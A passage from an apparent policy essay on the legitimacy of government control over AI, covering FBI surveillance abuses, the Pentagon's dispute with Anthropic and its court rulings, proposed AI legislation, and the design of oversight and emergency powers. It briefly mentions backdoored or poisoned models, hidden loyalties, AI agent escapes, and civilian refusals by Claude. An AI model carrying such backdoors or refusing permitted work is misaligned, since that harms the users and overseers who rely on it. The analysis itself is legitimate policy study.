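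OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The public learned of this from an American company rather than from a Chinese court or legislature.

### No probability for a seizure of power

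This record makes it quite likely that some officials will misuse AI surveillance, even in democracies. Secret agencies have misused much cruder tools in similar ways, and the FBI kept breaking the rules for years after a court told it to stop.

Small abuses, even frequent ones, don't show that anyone will use AI to seize power. Hundreds of thousands of improper searches did not overturn an election, and most of the people who ran them were not trying to. The probability of a coup can't be estimated by scaling up the number of small abuses.

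The history of coups doesn't show how likely abuse is. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975. That record, which would suggest a very low risk for the United States, comes from democracies whose leaders needed soldiers and officials to obey them. If AI removes that need, the risk may be far higher than the record suggests.

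In the earlier hypothetical comparison of risks, a secret state project was better than licensing only if its risk of a seizure of power was below 3.5%. We can't determine from the surveillance record whether the real risk is 1% or 8%, so the record can't settle the choice between them.

### When abuse prevents its own correction

A defender of state control could reply that American institutions eventually found and reduced these abuses. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the FBI's problems and prompting the reforms.

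But the 2024 law came about eight years after improper searches began to rise, and it depended on lawyers counting violations, judges issuing orders and legislators caring about the problem. The FBI improperly searched for information about people who can correct abuses, including legislators, a judge and journalists. An official who wanted to stay in power could use AI to look for embarrassing facts about all of them, or to find out who was talking to reporters.

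Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance each year that someone exposes an abuse and stops it. After eight years the chance that it is still going on is about 17%, and it keeps falling. Now suppose the abuser uses what he learns to weaken his opponents, so that the chance of correction halves every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%. After eight years there is about a 65% chance that the abuse continues, and that chance barely falls afterward. So a system that eventually corrects most abuses might not correct one that damages the system itself. A president with an obedient automated army might need only a few days to do that damage.

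Oversight bodies can be weakened without AI. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes. Two months later the FBI told its long-understaffed internal audit office that the office would lose its separate status and its assistant director's post. The inspector general's team had only one year of searches under the new law to study and would not conclude that the FBI's compliance problems were entirely in the past.

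### The reply that weak states invite abuse

People who want a strong state answer that if the government is too weak to abuse AI, somebody else will. In 2022 a criminal group called Conti attacked the Costa Rican government's computers, disrupted tax collection and customs, and called for the government's overthrow. The new president declared a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues fear that more capable AI would let small groups carry out such attacks more often. A foreign intelligence service could also steal a model or secretly alter one to serve its own interests, and a government with no experts of its own would have to rely on the developer to notice.

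Limits on surveillance can also make threats harder to detect. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the oversight board warned that the reforms may have made FBI agents reluctant to run searches that the law allows. Several officials told the inspector general's team that the FBI might miss a serious threat as a result. Neither source identifies an attack that resulted from this reluctance, but the worry is reasonable, because a rule that stops thousands of bad searches will probably stop some good ones.

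The reply is a strong objection to keeping the state ignorant of AI, but the power to inspect a developer differs from the power to watch the public. To look for hidden loyalties in AI models, a government needs skilled evaluators and access to a few companies' models and training records, but it does not need to read its citizens' messages or have an army that obeys one person.

The power to inspect developers is harder to separate from the power to search private communications when the danger comes from private users. If someone planned an attack with a model that anyone can download, inspecting the developer would not reveal it, and the police might have to search that person's communications. A government that could never do so would leave its citizens exposed to such people, but one that could search secretly, without recording the searches, would repeat the conditions in which the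 FBI's violations grew.

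## Is acting within the law enough? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The FBI's improper searches broke existing rules. It is harder to judge officials who want to do something that no rule forbids. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal work, and two courts disagreed about whether that was lawful.

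### From a contract to a ban

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always ruled out the two disputed uses. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit, the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

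A military operation abroad worsened the dispute. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a conservative account, says that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's part in the operation, and that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In Lin's milder account, an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about the use of Claude, and Dario Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

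Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous for the military to use or as too important for it to do without. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

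At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

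Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, using two statutes. It rested on a four-page memo that called Anthropic "hostile", written by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with the company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that pose a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

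| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down the designation, 27 August | Upheld the designation 2 to 1, 25 September |

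Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude during a battle. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

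That danger is real in principle, since Anthropic's own experiments have shown that a developer can train a model to misbehave on cue. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The danger is a reason to test every supplier's models carefully, as the Pentagon already did before installing each new Claude model.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit didn't need to find an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks "manipulates" how the product works. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", as RedState reports, but he read the statute as covering what a supplier does to its product, whatever the reason.

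Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. Similarly, if a library forbade people to "vandalise, deface or otherwise alter" its books, few readers would think a librarian broke the rule by rebinding a torn book, even though rebinding alters it. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

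A legal analysis in the National Law Review shows how broadly the majority's reading could apply. An online software company might count as a supply-chain risk because it can usually cut off a customer who stops paying, and so could "deny" the government its service. A company that sends out updates might also count, because it could "manipulate" its product.

Henderson's reading seems better to me. Every software maker decides how its product works, so a definition that covers all of them can't help a secretary tell dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests it wanted a wider power. But the change only widens who can pose a risk, and doesn't settle what they would have to do to pose one.

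### Whether the government punished criticism

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The two courts also looked at many of the same events and reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for speaking out. The Pentagon had accepted the limits on Claude for two years without calling them a security risk, and the private talks had been polite. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, so the government had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin held that it had not proved this.

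The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon acted against Anthropic because the company refused to accept a contract term. According to the National Law Review, the judges noted that the Pentagon had not retaliated during years of advocacy by the company, and had kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin thought the continuing talks weakened the Pentagon's case, because officials had told Anthropic that a deal was close, and they probably wouldn't have done so if they really feared sabotage by the company.

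The majority plausibly explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. But a disagreement over military terms does not explain why agencies with no role in national security had to stop too, or why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower designation under § 4713. The government conceded to Lin that no statute supported the ban on contractors.

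The courts also disagreed about procedure. The Pentagon had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with Anthropic. Lin thought a different assessor or an earlier hearing might have changed the result. At a hearing, for example, Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch off an installed model.

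The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could prefer a "clean break" to checking its systems one by one. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the court treated some procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If the petition describes the ruling fairly, this reasoning is troubling because it would excuse officials who have already made up their minds, the very officials a right to a hearing mainly protects people against.

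### The case for "all lawful use"

The government's main argument is that elected officials, rather than Anthropic's managers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws binding them. If Congress has left a military use of AI lawful, a company that forbids it puts its own judgment above that of the public's representatives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Christiano's argument from equality gives this complaint some support.

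The second argument is practical. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. The limits are also unclear in borderline cases, since people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance or how much human control a weapon needs. A commander who doesn't know how the supplier will interpret its terms can't plan around them. According to MeriTalk, Katsas found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage".

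Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI staying in the contract while keeping control over lawful uses.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that it could. The evidence that Claude would fail in battle is weaker. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The two limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it could not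 have enforced those limits during an operation. The majority relied instead on what Anthropic might train into later versions, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A promise to use AI only lawfully is also only as reliable as the checks on the people who interpret the law. When the military wants to use a model in secret, its own lawyers decide first whether the use is legal, and a court may never hear of it. The FBI's lawyers and supervisors were likewise supposed to keep its searches within the law.

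### The case for refusing

A seller can usually decide what it will sell and on what terms. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it found the limits unacceptable. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI soon agreed to terms that allowed all lawful purposes. The military could therefore still use AI for any lawful purpose, but it would need another company's model for the uses Anthropic refused.

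This answer depends on the government having other suppliers. If one developer had a model far better than any other, its refusal would come much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about, and the government would have a better argument for compelling the developer to cooperate. If Anthropic were that developer, it could still object to helping with something it thought wrong, but it could no longer say that its decision left the public's representatives free to choose.

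Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. This threatened relatively few people when analysts could examine only a few people's records. A model could combine such data with public posts and purchase records to produce a file on every adult, even if each record was legal to hold. "All lawful uses" might include compiling these files, although Congress never voted on it.

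This is a good argument for changing the law, and a good reason for a company not to take part in the meantime, but it doesn't give the company a right to set surveillance policy for the country. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason, claiming that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in them. A developer knows a lot about how its model can fail, and it may decline to supply the model for a use it considers unsafe, just as Estlund's doctor may decline to perform an operation she considers unsafe.

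The company's strongest complaint is about the punishment. Under Raz's conditions, officials have no authority to penalise a supplier for public statements they dislike. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying" and said nobody seriously believed Anthropic would sabotage the country. National Review is conservative and had little partisan reason to take the company's side. Officials' behaviour also supports the magazine's view, because in the same month the White House was talking with Anthropic about government use of the company's new Mythos model.

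The threat also affected people outside the company. Lin cites 38 workers in the AI industry who said the penalties discouraged professional debate about the dangers of AI. She asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit observed, however, that Anthropic's reported value had risen to more than $900 billion since its exclusion, so the label had not ruined the company. But Lin had suspended the broadest measures in March, and investors may have expected her to strike them down. The company's later success therefore doesn't show what the penalties would have done if no court had intervened. A smaller contractor might have given in before any judge ruled.

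### What the courts could settle

Judges restrained the government, but slowly and only in part. Lin temporarily blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's announcement, but her final ruling took another five months. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

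Anthropic has therefore won one case but remains excluded from military work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed to win only one of the cases to keep the exclusion in place. Another analysis in the National Law Review advises contractors to treat the surviving order as binding.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence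 for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

Whether Hegseth's designation of Anthropic was lawful depended on which statute he cited. Courts have to treat the statutes differently, since Congress can give officials a wide power in one law and a narrow one in another. But if legality were enough for legitimacy, Hegseth would have had the right to exclude Anthropic under § 4713 and not under § 3252, even though his reasons and the company's conduct were the same. The choice of statute doesn't affect whether those reasons were good.

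The courts also left open who ought to set the limits on military AI. Lin ruled on the penalties and left the Pentagon free to insist on "all lawful uses" from whichever supplier it chose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Under that reasoning, judges should not replace the secretary's judgment with their own. It doesn't show that the military should use AI to watch Americans, or that the secretary should make that decision when Congress is willing to make it.

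Congress could write limits on both disputed uses into law. These limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and no company executive could bargain them away for a contract. If legislators instead debated mass AI surveillance in public and voted to allow it within the Constitution, Anthropic could still refuse to sell Claude for that purpose, but it could no longer argue that legislators had failed to consider it.

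## Legal and political conditions for justified control

One of the main conditions for justified control is that officials use only powers that a legislature has granted, defined and given an end date. This guards against an executive that decides for itself how much power it has. Congress would meet this condition if it wrote limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Other conditions guard against regulators with conflicting jobs, secret programmes, timid courts and unexplained orders.

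### Powers that a legislature has granted

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized this. A 1947 law would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. Congress had considered including a power to seize factories in that law and decided against it. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman less than two months after the seizure. He returned the mills at once, and the workers struck for 53 days.

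Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion has had more influence than the majority's. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the matter.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act | At its greatest | Refusing a licence under a licensing law |
| Neither authorized nor opposed it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | Starting a secret AI project with money for general defence research |
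| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Seizing a developer by declaration |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. Seizing an AI developer would probably belong there too, because Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A president's lawyers might answer that letting a power lapse shows less opposition than voting against it.

The categories leave presidents some discretion. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that had freed the hostages in Tehran. No statute expressly allowed it, but the justices inferred permission from related laws and from Congress's long tolerance of similar deals. If Congress knows for years that officials are pressuring AI developers and does nothing, judges may likewise infer that it consents.

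If a law has an end date, the power it grants expires unless legislators renew it. The US government had used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the section lapse. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises legislation, the AI bill S. 2938 would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. End dates do less good if legislators renew out of habit, as they did for years with Section 702.

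### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A single statute can also grant a great deal of power. Senator Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had also covered systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, which could have included models much closer to today's.

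The bill would also pause work on less extreme systems, generally those whose training took at least 10^25 operations. With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, that much training would take about a month, and large developers own far more chips than that. During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a released model could not retrain the model to remove it.

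The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. It also reports that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Many current models can deceive people in tests, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how the department interpreted that trait.

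According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would let officials inspect models before release and order developers to disconnect, modify or disable them. The government could also confiscate assets linked to a violation. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

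These provisions mostly limit companies. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would forbid any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but that phrase alone doesn't make clear whether the ban applies to the government. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to a patent law in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" may be broader. If Congress also means to stop the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, it should name them. Otherwise a pause on private work could leave a government laboratory with exclusive access to the best systems.

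The reported provisions would also give the secretary of the new department two loosely defined powers. The first is to adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. But a secretary who could change it at will could raise it to exempt a favoured company or lower it to cover thousands of small ones. Congress could cap the yearly change and require the secretary to publish reasons. The second power is over the length of the pause, which has a condition for ending but no end date. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts in the department empty.

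Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would restrict the state directly. The bill would bar the military from using AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States and from letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Autonomous weapons would need human oversight and a manual override until they reached a "reliability threshold". If the Pentagon set that threshold, it could release itself from the oversight and override requirements.

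The Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee, and both lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass under Republican control. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House version, wants a pause and a ban to top the Democrats' agenda from the first day. But the president can veto a bill, and even sympathetic groups disagree about the proposal. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

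### Keeping promoters and users out of the regulator

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the Minerals Management Service had other duties that got in the way of safety. This agency of the US Interior Department leased out the seabed for oil drilling, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in 2010, the department gave those jobs to separate bodies.

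The Commerce Department has a similar mix of jobs in AI. It promotes American technology abroad, issued the June order against Anthropic, and contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The draft Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in statute but keep it in the department, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office. An earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would also put its regulator there. A statute would make it harder for a secretary to abolish CAISI, but its evaluators would still work for someone whose duties include promoting the products they test.

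Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department in 1975 because the board investigates plane crashes, and sometimes the department's own rules or inspectors are at fault. The board can only recommend changes, so it has no rules of its own to defend. A similar board could investigate escapes by AI agents even if Congress never agreed on a licensing law.

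The department in the Sanders bill would neither sell AI nor run an army, which separates those roles better. However, the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. Fixed terms used to give regulators some protection, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

The Trump administration prefers to have no special AI regulator. Forkast reports that in September the G20 countries endorsed principles advising governments to apply existing sector rules instead. This is sensible for an AI system that reads X-rays, because medical regulators already know how to judge medical evidence. But no sector regulator is responsible for checking, before release, whether a general model might help someone design a weapon.

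Separate agencies may also withhold information from one another. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had failed to pass on to the FBI what it knew about two of the hijackers. An AI law that divides work among agencies therefore has to specify who must share incident reports and how quickly.

### Reviewers who can see and understand the secrets

Some oversight has to take place in secret, so someone outside the executive needs both a clearance and the ability to understand the material. In 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a warrantless wiretapping programme but forbade him to discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate what he had heard. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than two years later.

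A legislator who read in a classified report that evaluators had found no hidden loyalty in an AI model would need someone to tell her whether their tests could have found one. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment for such work, but closed it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. It could create a similar office and give its staff security clearances and direct access to test records.

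Inspectors general do similar work inside departments, and one of them documented the FBI's improper searches. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Reviewers who work for Congress are harder to remove. The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, although departments can still refuse to give that office documents.

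Congress can also demand reports. A defence law of December 2025 set up a Pentagon committee to study where AI is heading and what risks it brings. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report to Congress. By then the Democrats will control the congressional committees that receive it.

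The election also lets new committee chairs call the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force to testify, subpoena records and attach limits to the money Congress grants. New House leaders can decide which bills get a vote, which matters because oversight already has support in both parties. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ten House members from both parties asked the leadership in September to speed up AI oversight bills.

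But overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The same president will run the executive branch until January 2029. Elections are also slow. The June order lasted 18 days, and voters had no say over it until November. Voters can't punish officials for a programme they have never heard of, and they can't undo a theft of model weights or a seizure of power.

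### Courts that ask to see the evidence

Judges can act between elections, but they have often taken the government's word on security. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report even though no judge had read it. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment.

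A judge can avoid this mistake by reading the evidence in private. The harder problem is that the other side can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called "special advocates", who see the secret material and argue for the person affected but usually can't discuss it with that person afterwards. In a 2009 case about terrorism suspects under house restrictions, Britain's highest court ruled that the government must also tell suspects enough about the allegations to let them respond, and that it can't rely on the secret evidence if it won't.

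Under a rule like this, Commerce officials would have had to tell Anthropic in June roughly how someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Some of Anthropic's staff worked on classified contracts, so the court could have let cleared engineers examine the details. Officials could still have halted the model for a few days before the hearing.

Judges would need independent technical advice, since each side's experts would have an interest in the result. Even with that advice, some judges would defer to officials. The two Anthropic rulings show how differently courts can treat the same officials' claims about security. In an authoritarian state, technical advice wouldn't make judicial review independent, because judges who depend on the ruling party can't safely reject its evidence.

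### Reasons, names and appeals

Most people affected by an AI order will never reach a court. The June order cut off every customer of Fable 5, and a small firm that had built its product on the model had received no letter it could answer and had no official to call. Abiri proposes what he calls a credible second look, with an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial review by a published deadline, and a remedy. He also wants regulators to publish their rules in plain language, log changes, and reply to people who request changes.

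He wants the remedy to correct the rule as well as the individual decision. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, shows why. The government used an automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare benefits and wrongly claimed money from about 433,000 people. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled several times that the method was unlawful. The government accepted those rulings without appealing, which kept the question away from a court that could have set a precedent. It continued to use the method until 2019. An AI agency could similarly concede to each developer that appealed while keeping a bad standard for everyone else. Publishing the appeal decisions would make this harder.

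A named official must also sign the decision and write down the reasons for it. If several agencies and companies improvised the June order together, as the Cairo Review's analyst believes, each could later say that another had made the choice. An official who has to put her name to her reasons also has more incentive to check them first.

Abiri cites an experiment showing that people can accept authority that is not legitimate. Researchers in China found that people viewed policies as more rightful when the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts and even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect than legal forms. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an institution publishes rules and holds consultations that change nothing. One test for this is whether appeals ever succeed and whether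 the agency then changes its standard.

### Protection for people who report abuse

Reviewers and judges depend on someone telling them where to look. In 2019 an American intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence at first kept it from Congress, and legislators learned of it only because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump fired the inspector general the next year.

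An intelligence officer's complaint about the Super Intelligence Force might go to the force's own chair, Jay Clayton, because he is also the director of national intelligence. Congress could let staff take a complaint directly to its committees when it concerns the official who would normally forward it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids the largest developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. If the federal government took over a developer and classified its work, the staff could lose protection, because the main federal whistleblower law excludes employees of the intelligence agencies. Several employees of AI companies publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, but disclosing a test result is much riskier than stating an opinion.

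Whistleblowing also works less well as AI replaces the people who might do it. In the earlier example, cutting a plot from 500 people to ten raised its chance of staying secret from 0.7% to about 90%. If better protection raised each person's chance of reporting the plot from 1% to 5%, the ten would still keep the secret 60% of the time. To get back to 0.7%, each of them would need about a 40% chance of reporting it. A law is unlikely to achieve that when a president has chosen the ten for their loyalty.

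### Emergency powers that become harder to renew

All these checks take time, which officials may not have in an emergency. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. The emergency powers would then end unless a majority voted to continue them for about two months, and each further extension would need a larger majority, up to 80%.

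The table applies this to both chambers of the US Congress, assuming every member votes and ignoring the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

| Period | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None | None |
| Next two months | Majority | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 | 31 |
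| Each later two months | 80% | 348 | 80 | 21 |

For an emergency to last a year, the legislature would have to approve it six times, the last three by majorities of at least 80%. By then the president would need the support of most of the opposition as well as his own party. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that people with no reason to flatter the president would gather the facts for the next vote.

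American law is now almost the opposite. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year without Congress's approval, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. Congress can vote to end an emergency by resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued because the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The 41 senators who supported Trump would have been too few for even the first extension under Ackerman's rule.

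South Africa's constitution sets milder limits on emergency powers. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it by majority vote, and later extensions need 60%. During COVID-19, the government instead used an ordinary disaster law that let a minister renew the restrictions every month without a vote, and the state of disaster lasted two years. A strict emergency rule is therefore of little use if the government can get similar powers more easily under another statute, as it might under export controls for AI.

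High thresholds may also fail to restrain a frightened legislature. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, and the following July, after the attack in Nice, by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met an 80% threshold. Minorities can misuse the thresholds too. Late in an AI emergency, 21 senators could threaten to end the halt on a dangerous model unless they won an unrelated concession. Congress could deal with a lasting danger by passing an ordinary law, which would take the matter out of the emergency system.

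The thresholds don't limit what a president can do alone in the first week or two. That may be long enough for someone with a transformative system to make the later votes meaningless. So the kind of power a statute grants matters more than when the votes happen. A statute could let officials stop a training run or a release immediately, since a halt is reversible, but forbid them to take a company's model and use it for themselves until Congress had voted.

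### Whether law can bind an executive in a crisis

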